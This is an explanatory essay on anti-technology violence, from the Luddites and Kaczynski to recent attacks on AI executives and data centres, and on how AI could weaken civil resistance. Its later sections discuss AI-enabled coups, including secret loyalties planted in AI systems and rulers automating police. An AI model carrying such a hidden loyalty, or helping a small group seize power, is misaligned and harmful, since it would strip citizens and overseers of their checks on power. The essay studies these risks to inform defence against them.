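By 1811 many English textile workers could gain little by withholding their labour, because employers could replace them with machines or with cheaper, less skilled people. Some broke the machines instead. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they did so only after their attempts to secure negotiations, regulation and protection had repeatedly failed. Parliament had also banned trade unions in 1799, which left workers few legal ways to bargain.

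### Ludd and Swing

The Luddite attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where men who claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, smashed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in three months. In 1812 the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, more than Wellington had first taken to Portugal to fight Napoleon's army. In April 1812 Luddites shot dead a Yorkshire manufacturer, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. In 1816 Luddites destroyed 55 machines at John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough, and Heathcoat moved his business to Devon. The movement was over by the end of 1817.

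Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a while, but the machines kept spreading. In Yorkshire, the number of mechanical shears for finishing cloth rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, according to the historian E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). By then about a third of the 3,378 men in the trade had no work.

The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 did better. Threshing grain by hand gave them much of their winter work, and threshing machines were taking it away. From August 1830 they broke the machines across southern and eastern England, burned haystacks and demanded higher wages, often after sending the farmer a letter signed "Captain Swing". They killed nobody. Courts tried nearly 2,000 of them, sent about 500 to Australia and had 19 hanged.

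Historians had blamed the Swing riots on bad harvests, stingy poor relief and the enclosure of common land. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested the role of threshing machines. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify parishes with the machines, and found that those parishes had far more riots. That alone is weak evidence that the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have bought them where they already got on badly with their workers. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type, which labour disputes could not have affected. Threshing machines were mainly useful for wheat, and parishes whose soil suited wheat had more machines and more unrest.

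This method works only if labourers in wheat-growing areas had no other reason to riot. That is debatable, since wheat farms left many of them short of work in winter even without machines. The explanation is more convincing, though, because the machines increased rioting less where labourers could find other jobs, and more where enclosure had already made them poor. If the same holds for AI, mass layoffs would be most likely to lead to violence where people can't find other work.

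In *Captain Swing* (1969), Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the same scale for years. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831, which helped pass the Great Reform Act the next year. The labourers still couldn't vote, and a harsher Poor Law followed in 1834.

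Farmers gave in partly because the machines saved them little money. Labour was cheap, some farmers had bought machines only to keep up with their neighbours, and some magistrates publicly advised farmers to stop using them. Like the supermarkets that dropped genetically modified food, the farmers had a cheap alternative, whereas a frontier AI developer that gave up its data centres would have no business left.

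### Kaczynski's bombs

Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. His targets included computer scientists, a geneticist and the president of an airline. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his manifesto, and the Washington Post printed it that September. In it he wrote, as if he were a group, that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression on the public.

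The publication of his manifesto ended Ted Kaczynski's bombing campaign. His brother David recognised the ideas and turns of phrase and went to the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He died in prison in 2023. There is no sign that the bombings slowed computing or genetics, both of which advanced enormously during the 17 years of his campaign. The bombings did win him readers, including some, like Bill Joy, who were appalled by the murders. He hoped to start a revolution, but his influence today is mainly on people who want to attack technology.

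### Attacks since late 2025

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes most of the recent attacks. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, studies anti-technology extremism, which means support for violence or sabotage to destroy modern technology or one kind of it. The incidents below happened, but nobody has proved in court who was responsible for any of them.

| Date | What happened | Who may have done it |
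|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Arson at the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France | An anarchist cell claimed it |
| January 2026 | Arson on power cables in Berlin, which cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), an anarchist network, claimed it |
| 6 April 2026 | 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor | Unproven; a note under the doormat read "No Data Centers" |
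| 6–7 April 2026 | Fires at a university technology site in Pisa and at electrical facilities near Bourges, France | Anarchist cells claimed both |
| 10 April 2026 | A firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco | Daniel Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty |
| September 2026 | Smashed windows and graffiti at two AI buildings in Montreal | Police suspect about ten people |

A claim of responsibility is fairly good evidence of motive but weaker evidence of who carried out an attack, since a small group can gain attention by claiming someone else's. The Vulkangruppe said it was resisting the fossil fuel industry and AI's energy-intensive data centres, but most of the people who lost electricity in January were ordinary Berliners. The group's costliest attack, in 2024, was on the power supply to Tesla's factory outside the city. The factory, which is still operating, stopped production for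 several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

On 3 April 2026, before any attack took place, police detained a 26-year-old in Rome who was allegedly planning terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. He allegedly ran an Instagram account that mixed praise of wild nature with instructions for making weapons. The account had more than 200,000 followers, most of whom presumably followed it for the nature content.

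The Indianapolis shooting came less than a week after Gibson had supported a data centre in his district. It is the most serious known case of a wider problem. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how local officials are being threatened as opposition to data centres spreads across the country. Councillors are vulnerable because they have no bodyguards and anyone can look up their home addresses.

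*Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that vandals in Montreal broke the windows of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and that somebody sprayed "burn the data centers" on a wall. Mila was a strange target, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could destroy humanity. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

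### The case against Moreno-Gama

Federal prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama, who is 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to Courthouse News. They say he threw the firebomb at about 3:30 in the morning and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, authorities say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors also say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, and that he had written about his opposition to AI companies.

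He pleaded not guilty in state court in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports. He also faces federal charges, which carry five to 20 years in prison for destroying property with explosives and up to ten for possessing an unregistered firearm, according to the Justice Department's *Texas man faces multiple federal charges* (2026).

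His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). By July she was saying that he had been acutely psychotic. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence had not yet asked for that. A judge had already refused to release him, finding that he might well be seriously ill but was still dangerous. At the July hearing, the court set 19 August as the date when prosecutors would have to show that they had enough evidence for a trial.

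Police have also considered whether he had help. In *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, Maxwell (2026) reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though this is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Mental illness and ideology can both be part of the explanation. In a 2015 study, Emily Corner and Paul Gill found signs of mental illness in nearly a third of lone-actor terrorists but only about one in thirty members of terrorist groups. A psychotic person's delusions may draw on the news, and in 2026 AI was in the news constantly. If that happened here, the attack shows that AI has become a prominent fear, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a violent movement is forming.

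### Three grievances and three milieus

*Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) divides grievances about technology into three kinds. Material grievances concern people's livelihoods, as when a machine takes their job. Ontological grievances concern what it is to be human. People feel that technology cuts them off from each other and from nature, or turns them into parts of a machine. Existential grievances concern survival. Violent resistance grows out of this third kind, because people who think the existence of modern technology threatens humanity or the planet see no point in regulating it.

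He finds this current in three milieus that otherwise have little in common:

- Insurrectionary anarchists think that a technological elite is building a "prison-society". They mostly attack property.
- Eco-extremists fight for wild nature against civilisation and accept indiscriminate violence. The best-known network, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011. It has claimed 48 attacks but seems to have faded.
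- Eco-fascists believe that technology breaks the bond between a race and its land. They share the far right's taste for mass killing.

All three see technology as a single "megamachine", so they regard an attack on a power line, a laboratory or a chief executive as an attack on the same thing. They also work alone or in small cells, which makes them hard to infiltrate and probably hard to expand.

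The scheme fits the fires in Europe well but the American cases badly. Someone who shoots at a councillor's house over a data centre may have no objection to cars or televisions. People who fear extinction by AI often love technology, as Eliezer Yudkowsky does, and want civilisation to survive, whereas eco-extremists want it to fall. Lubrano acknowledges that the Altman and Indianapolis cases may involve people with no ties to any milieu.

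He also describes an escalation, which is harder to establish. He says that nobody has a full database of anti-technology attacks and that many are listed in existing databases under other headings. Europol's figures don't show whether these attacks are increasing either. Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, but many had nothing to do with technology, and a share can rise just because other attacks become rarer. The cluster of incidents in April 2026 is striking, but clusters can occur by chance, and reporters look harder for a second case after the first.

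### Nobody to blame

In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says he is only following orders. Those orders come from the bank, which gets its own orders from somewhere in the East, and the farmer asks who he can shoot.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher, thinks that AI puts many more people in the farmer's position. He calls it the "accountability gap", and it works roughly like this:

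1. An AI system contributes to a decision that hurts someone. It might reject a claim for benefits or make their job unnecessary.
2. Many people had a part in the decision, including those who designed, bought and operated the system, but none of them clearly made it.
3. The injured person cannot find anybody to hold responsible, and appeals are slow, expensive or unavailable.
4. They stay angry and settle on somebody or something they can see, such as a famous chief executive, a local politician or a data centre.

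Protecting some targets could therefore shift the danger to others. If executives hire bodyguards, an attacker may choose a researcher or a councillor. The theory also suggests giving people a named official who can explain and reverse a decision, a remedy that doesn't involve policing.

Steinbeck's farmer shows that the gap is older than AI, and large organisations have always produced it. Nor is it needed to explain either of the American attacks, because Gibson had supported the data centre and Altman runs OpenAI, so both were obvious people to blame. The theory would better explain a case in which someone whom an algorithm had refused a mortgage set fire to an unrelated data centre. Lubrano nevertheless takes the gap as a reason to expect more attacks.

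Veilleux-Lepage offers a framework for recognising grievances and likely targets, but he does not forecast how much violence there will be or when. He accepts that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and that only a handful have allegedly acted on them, so grievance may be necessary for this kind of violence but is far from sufficient.

### From fear to support for violence

A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* surveyed American adults about technology and violence. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from the extremism research network GNET, gives the study's central finding as "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence". A robust association is one that survives changes in the analysis, but it may still be small. A survey taken at one time also can't show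 whether fear of technology makes people favour violence. People who distrust every institution might well score high on both.

Careless answers can create such an association too, since someone who ticks "agree" for every question appears both frightened and supportive of violence. Earlier surveys had typically put American support for partisan violence at around 18.5%. In 2022, Sean Westwood and colleagues used clearer questions and accounted for inattentive respondents, and their typical estimate was 2.9%. The same caution applies to an Emerson College poll from December 2024, in which 41% of voters under 30 called the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, at least somewhat acceptable.

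Even 2.9% of American adults is nearly eight million people. If ten of them had attacked AI targets, that would be about one in 800,000. Support for violence is therefore almost useless for predicting who will commit it, but it may still matter, because sympathisers can hide an attacker or encourage the next one. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) quotes a comment that attacks like the one on Altman's house "should be a nightly occurrence", and notes that Moreno-Gama was reportedly inspired by Thompson's alleged killer.

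In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, McCabe (2026) examines how earlier terrorist causes emerged to help assess whether anti-AI violence will grow. American environmental and animal rights extremism is a useful comparison. Extremists in these movements carried out 239 arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010, without killing anybody. By the end of that period, after a wave of federal arrests, the attacks had become rare even though public concern about the climate had grown, so a popular grievance doesn't guarantee continued violence.

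### Does violence help the cause?

A company can replace an executive who is killed. UnitedHealthcare had a new chief executive within two months of Thompson's death. Fear of attack can do more to obstruct an organisation's work. In 2004 the University of Cambridge dropped a planned primate research centre, partly because of the cost of protecting it from animal rights extremists. Campaigners also frightened banks and insurers away from Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested products on animals. In response, the government provided the company with a bank account and insurance, Parliament passed a new law, and courts jailed the campaign's leaders, and Huntingdon survived. A government willing to protect an animal-testing company in this way would surely protect a frontier AI developer too.

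Intimidation is more likely to work on councillors, who are often part-time and can resign. But opponents of data centres would lose a lot if it did, because they win most often at public hearings, and officials who fear the public hold fewer hearings.

Violence may also affect a movement's peaceful members, who did not choose it. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, meaning the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderate wing. An extreme wing can help by making moderates look reasonable, or by giving the authorities a reason to deal with them. It can also discredit everyone who shares its aims. There is decent evidence for both:

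| Research | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haines (1984) | Donations to American civil rights groups, 1957–1970 | Moderate groups received more as radical ones grew |
| Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) | Experiments on 2,772 people about animal rights and climate groups | Radical tactics by one group raised support for a moderate one |
| Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) | Spanish opinion before and after a riot in Barcelona | Support for the linked protest movement fell by about 12 points |
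| Wasow (2020) | White voters near protests in the 1960s | Violent protests moved votes to the Republicans, peaceful ones to the Democrats |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Brent Simpson and colleagues measured support for a moderate group that people could easily tell apart from the radical one. Omar Wasow measured how the cause fared at an election, and concluded that violence had probably lost the Democrats the presidency in 1968. So violence can bring a moderate organisation more donations while making the laws it wants harder to pass.

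PauseAI has an incentive to make the distinction between peaceful and violent opponents obvious, as it did after Sam Kirchner disappeared. A loose coalition of neighbours finds this harder because it has no spokesman to disown a gunman. Even so, the Indianapolis shooting did no visible damage to the neighbours' cause. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply over a period that includes the shooting. It might have risen further without the shooting, but the harm can't have been very large.

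Someone who is convinced that AI will kill everyone may not care about polls, and may reason like de Garis's Terrans that a few deaths are acceptable to prevent far more. That reasoning leaves out how much the killing would reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that murdering an executive delays nothing but makes the treaty one percentage point less likely. The murder then raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which, with eight billion people alive, is an expected eight million extra deaths. An attacker could reply that the shock would make a treaty *more* likely, but would need to be very confident of that, and the research doesn't justify such confidence.

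The calculation is different for governments, because a state acting under a treaty could stop every developer at once, while a lone attacker can at best interrupt one. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, as a last resort, to enforce an international ban. Critics have treated this as a call for violence, and in a sense it is, as is any law enforced by police. These arguments also don't settle what people may do to a dictator who has closed the courts and cancelled elections, or to the power supply of a rogue AI.

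### Watching the critics

According to Lubrano, Europol and some national intelligence agencies now recognise anti-technology violence as a threat. The American government's new counter-terrorism strategy names far-left terrorism as one of its main priorities. Lubrano thinks this focus is poorly suited to anti-technology violence, because such violence also comes from the far right and from people with no ideology, and because anarchist attacks in Europe rarely injure anybody.

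The danger is that police will watch the wrong people, as British police have done before. An undercover officer, Mark Kennedy, spent seven years among environmental activists. Because prosecutors had withheld his recordings, judges in 2011 quashed the convictions of 20 people, none of them terrorists, who had planned to occupy a power station.

Companies also watch their opponents. In 2020 the news site Motherboard published leaked Amazon documents that described how the company's security staff had monitored trade unions and climate groups, including Greenpeace and Fridays for Future. Amazon replied that it kept its employees, buildings and stock safe like any responsible business, and that everything it did was lawful. In 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the AI policy group Encode. OpenAI demanded his private messages about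 the company with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Encode had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group. A subpoena is a normal legal tool that a judge can limit, so it isn't surveillance of the kind described in the Amazon documents, but it can still frighten a group with a handful of staff.

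AI companies have a real security problem. Someone threw a firebomb at Altman's gate, and OpenAI has good reason to keep a list of people who have threatened its staff, but that list should not include everyone who has marched past its building.

Lubrano argues that treating lawful critics as threats makes violence more likely. The critics learn that legal methods don't work and only get them watched, as the extremists had told them, and a few join the extremists. The Luddites' history fits this account, and there is some statistical support for it. Gary LaFree and colleagues examined six major British measures against terrorism in Northern Ireland and found that only one, a large military operation in 1972, was clearly followed by fewer attacks, while several were followed by more. But the IRA could recruit from whole neighbourhoods that resented the army. Nobody has shown that AI's violent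 opponents have a similar base, so heavy policing might cause less of a backlash in their case.

A more practical reason to keep lawful critics on good terms with the police is that they may notice warning signs of violence. Kaczynski's brother identified him after the FBI had failed to for 17 years. A member of Stop AI warned the police about Kirchner. Months before the attack on Altman's house, Moreno-Gama had reportedly suggested in a podcast interview "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing Thompson. Somebody who hears a remark like that at a campaign meeting is much less likely to report it if they think the police will open a file on everyone in the room.

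## What people can withhold once AI does the work

A government that wants to clear a square needs people willing to do it, and sometimes it can't find them. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the members out. The soldiers moved slowly, citizens and parliamentary staff got in their way, and enough members reached the chamber to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the public's resistance and the passive conduct of the troops and police.

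Obedient machines would not have moved slowly. Strikes, boycotts and permit fights all work on an opponent who needs something from people, and so does a crowd that faces a line of police. A ruler or a company owner whose AI can do the work, and obeys, may need much less. (A rogue AI is a different matter, because nobody would be giving it orders.)

### Why rulers need people

The American political scientist Gene Sharp, whose writings activists have used from Serbia to Burma, based his theory of resistance on this need. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argues that rulers have no power of their own and must draw it from the society they govern. He lists six sources of this power. The last column below gives the likely effect of AI on each, and is not from Sharp.

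| Source of power | Who supplies it now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People who accept the ruler's right to rule | Little directly, though propaganda gets cheaper |
| Human resources | Workers, officials and soldiers | AI and robots could do much of the work |
| Skills and knowledge | Engineers, accountants, administrators | AI could supply most of them |
| Intangible factors, such as habits of obedience | Families, schools, religions | Persuasive chatbots might strengthen the habits |
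| Material resources | Taxpayers and businesses | Income could come from data centres instead of wages |
| Sanctions | Police, judges and jailers | AI could take over surveillance first and force later |

People can cut off these supplies. Workers stop work, officials put off carrying out their instructions, and soldiers become lax or mutiny. If enough of them keep it up for long enough, Sharp writes, the rulers become ordinary people again. How far they thwart a ruler depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions join them, and how much the ruler relies on them.

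Organisers work on the first two of these quantities, but automation affects the last. If a ruler needs nothing from the strikers, an entire country can strike without effect. Sharp's theory allows for this. *Groundwork for Nonviolent Action*, a part of his main book, accepts that a ruler's power is unlimited to the extent that its sources are unlimited. *Nonviolence and the Extremely Ruthless Opponent* similarly argues that a ruler can treat people he needs nothing from as brutally as people he considers subhuman.

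Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, argues that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects is too simple, since in a bureaucracy, for example, nearly everyone has both a boss and subordinates. He also thinks Sharp neglects technology. A community that can feed and shelter itself can refuse to cooperate for longer than one that relies on outsiders. By that standard, people who live on state payments funded by AI would be in a very weak position, because the state could stop the payments.

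### How often it has worked

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth examined 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They included only campaigns to overthrow a regime or win territory that had at least 1,000 participants, and they counted a campaign as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. India's independence movement counts as only a partial success because the British took longer than that to leave, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

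Their explanation is that peaceful campaigns attract more people, and more kinds of people, so they are better at persuading a ruler's supporters to change sides. In October 2000, when Serbians converged on Belgrade to demand that Slobodan Milošević leave office, police ignored an order to fire on them. Some officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) argues that nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. These controls address the concern that peaceful methods may look better than they are because people choose them where the regime is already weak. Alexei Anisin has objected that the original data left out failed peaceful uprisings and successful violent ones, and overlooked crowds that threw stones and burned cars.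 Chenoweth and others have since expanded the data, which barely changed the result. Among 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

The best-known finding from this research is the 3.5% rule. In 2013 Chenoweth noticed that nearly every campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak had succeeded. In the United States that would be almost 12 million people. There are at least two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, both small monarchies with powerful foreign protectors. Chenoweth calls the figure a "rule of thumb", and Harvard Kennedy School's *3.5% rule* explains that it might hold because, when that many people are active, a much larger share of the public probably sympathises. The same turnout without that wider sympathy would not have the same effect.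 The rule also comes from attempts to topple governments, so it can't be used to estimate how many marchers it would take to get a law on AI passed.

In the 1990s, 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but since 2010 fewer than 34% have, compared with 8% of violent ones. (Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, from the lab that Chenoweth directs, puts the share of mass movements for democracy defeated since 2010 at about 90%, so the two must be counting different things.) In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements themselves. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, organisers relied too much on street marches and social media, and more than half of peaceful campaigns had a violent fringe, up from about a third.

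By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more emphasis on the security forces, who now change sides less often. Governments have learned from cases like Serbia to train officers to resist sympathy for the crowd, remove those whose loyalty they doubt, and borrow troops from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan from Russia. A Saudi soldier is unlikely to have relatives in a Bahraini crowd. Rulers were looking for police without ties to protesters well before anyone could build drones to do the job.

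### What AI replaces

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how a state could come to need its people less and less without anybody planning it. They think governments serve citizens' interests largely because governments depend on citizens, and they discuss three things citizens supply: taxes, security forces and the legal system.

A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to educate workers and keep them healthy. If most income came from AI, the government would have more reason to look after the data centres. The closest example today is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil money instead of its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. This is false of Saudi Arabia and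 Oman, which have spent oil money generously on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. A government that lives on AI might therefore keep its people comfortable and still leave them unable to remove it.

It isn't certain that oil wealth weakens democracy. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Oil may mostly preserve whatever political system was there when it was found. If AI does the same, the timing of any protections against it would be very important.

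*Position* argues that governments should tax AI while they still have an incentive to share the money. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on redistributed AI profits lose their economic leverage over the state and become economically dependent on it. An AI tax that pays for everyone's income could also make the government independent of their work. It would be safer to pay some of the money into funds that citizens own, though a government that controls the courts could still seize those.

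Security forces limit a ruler in two ways. Individual officers can refuse an order, and because officers come from the population, a ruler who harms too many people risks angering their families. AI weakens both limits as it replaces officers. It also reduces the number of people a ruler needs for spying, because software can read messages and recognise faces. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and perhaps 189,000 informers to watch 16 million people, or one watcher for every 57.

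Surveillance can also protect a ruler from defections by preventing crowds from forming, so that soldiers never have to decide whether to shoot at protesters. Cebul (2025) writes in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* that governments are getting better at finding and stopping dissidents in advance, which cuts off the process by which mass protests win over soldiers.

Judges and other legal officials use discretion every day, and one who thinks a rule is cruel can often find a reason not to apply it. An AI that applied the rule would do so every time. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt such systems anyway, because they are cheaper, because rival states will have them, and because AI officials don't take bribes or build their own power bases. Daily life could improve. Crime might fall and government offices might answer letters, even as elections continued but mattered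 less each time.

### A faster route

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, are concerned with somebody who doesn't wait for a slow drift. Even dictators now rely on other people to fight and to run the government, and those people can refuse. AI that surpassed top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove that obstacle, including in established democracies. The likeliest culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, summarises three dangers:

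- Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally, instead of to the law or the institution.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into an AI system during its development, and others might then install the system in an army without knowing.
- A few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three forms such a coup could take. A group could take over an existing army, a group could build a private force, or an elected leader could gradually remove checks on his power. Yoon's attempt was closest to the first. It failed within hours because it needed hundreds of people to act quickly and many of them held back.

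The private army seems the least likely for now. A company would need factories, land and a lot of electricity to build one, and a government with a working army would probably notice. An elected leader already has legal authority over the police and the army, and can automate them in the name of efficiency.

### A small model of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained the spread of democracy by the threat of revolt in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In a simplified version of their model, an elite takes a share s of a country's income and everyone else gets 1 − s. If the others revolt and win, they take everything, but the conflict destroys a share d of it. Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model assumes that a revolt succeeds. Suppose, as an addition for illustration, that it succeeds with probability p, and that failure leaves the rebels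 with nothing. Revolt then pays if

p(1 − d) > 1 − s

Suppose the elite takes 60% of income and a revolt destroys 30%. People get 40% if they don't revolt, 70% if they revolt and win, and nothing if they revolt and lose. A revolt raises their expected income only if their chance of winning is above 0.4/0.7, or about 57%.

The elite can prevent a revolt by taking less. The most it can take without making revolt worthwhile is 1 − p(1 − d). With d still at 0.3, the success rates of nonviolent campaigns give a rough idea of how this limit moves:

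| Chance of success | What a revolt is worth (% of income) | The most the elite can take (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, as in the 1990s | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| 34%, just above the rate since 2010 | 23.8 | 76.2 |
| 10%, with partly automated police | 7 | 93 |
| 1%, with fully automated police | 0.7 | 99.3 |

The last two probabilities are invented, and the historical ones come from campaigns that people chose to start, presumably when they thought they could win. The direction matters more than the numbers. Automated police lower p, and every fall in p lets the elite keep more. The elite doesn't have to become crueller to do this, because it no longer needs to make concessions to stay safe.

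Automation can also give people more reason to revolt. If AI replaces workers, the elite's share may rise without any decision to take more. At a share of 95%, people have so little to lose that revolt is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds about 7%. Whether they revolt therefore depends on which falls faster, their income or their chance of success.

However, if AI made the economy ten times larger, a 5% share would equal half of the old economy, more than the 40% people had before. Under the formula, a 10% chance of success would still justify the gamble, since the prize has grown too, but people with comfortable lives rarely bet everything on odds like that. The formula also treats the public as one person, so it leaves out the free-rider problem. On the other hand, it overstates the losses from failure, because most people who join a failed peaceful campaign don't lose everything.

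Acemoglu and Robinson's most important idea is that elites facing a serious but temporary threat sometimes extended the vote because it was harder to take back than other concessions. An elite that promised a crowd higher wages could break its word once the crowd went home. Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried Britain's Great Reform Act in 1832, said he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". An elite with automated police would have less reason to grant such rights, and less reason to respect the rights people already have.

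### What AI has done for repression so far

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China. "AI-tocracy" (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments bought more face recognition technology after unrest in their area. Fine weather normally brings out more protesters, but it had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. The evidence is convincing, but it concerns cameras in a country that already had a large, loyal police force to act on the footage.

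Newer cases are less systematic, but they show how widely the tools have spread. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones, face recognition and a phone app to catch women who did not cover their hair. The same month, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. In October, OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to the Chinese government. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would check travel bookings against police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs and other people labelled "high-risk".

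In each of these cases AI finds people, or would find them, and human officials do the rest, which still limits governments. Identifying everyone in a crowd is of little use to a government that isn't prepared to punish them all. In March 2025 Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march and let police use face recognition to identify and fine anyone who went. More than 100,000 people are thought to have marched in June, a record, and police then announced that they would not fine the participants.

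Soldiers also still change sides. In October 2025, after weeks of protests in Madagascar over water and power cuts, an army unit told other forces to refuse orders to shoot. The president fled and the army took power. In January 2026, however, Iran's forces mostly stayed loyal and killed thousands of protesters. Robots would matter most to rulers like Madagascar's, whose men are not loyal enough, because a ruler with enough loyal men can carry out a massacre without robots.

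### What people might keep

People can have power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the best-protected groups in most rich democracies because they vote and own property. If AI left everyone with little paid work, votes and property could protect them in the same way. But today's pensioners rely on courts and police staffed by working people who expect to grow old themselves. An automated state would have to uphold voting and property rights without that shared interest.

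Some skills may also stay scarce. If AI did 95% of the work, the people who still repaired power stations or ran chip factories could have enormous leverage, much as American dockworkers did in 2024. But a small group costs less to buy off than a large one, so a ruler who depends on 10,000 technicians can make them all rich and ignore everyone else.

AI can help organisers too. Chenoweth's lab is studying whether it could help movements plan strategy and find a regime's less committed allies. Research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking suggests that careful targeting can set off a wave of defections even when few people take part. Such targeting would partly make up for the decline in numbers, though it helps less if the allies have nothing the ruler needs. Organisers who use a company's chatbot also have to trust the company with their plans, so models they can run on their own computers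 are safer.

AI systems might refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers do. In the January 2026 version of its principles for Claude, Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and instructs it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A model that reliably refused such help would be a better safeguard than most armies because, unlike soldiers, it could not be coerced by threats against family.

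The weakness of relying on AI to refuse orders is that somebody decides what the model will refuse. Soldiers make up their own minds, so some may refuse when others don't, and one refusal can encourage the next. Copies of a single model will tend to make the same choice, so whoever retrains it can change how a whole force behaves at once. A government can also change suppliers, as the American military did when Anthropic refused its terms.

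Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This protects well against a secret loyalty in any one system, but it also lets a ruler turn to another system when one refuses an order. To prevent this, the law would have to require every supplier's system to refuse the same unlawful orders, and outsiders would have to test whether each one did. Davidson and colleagues also recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the most capable systems, all of which require a government willing to limit its own power.

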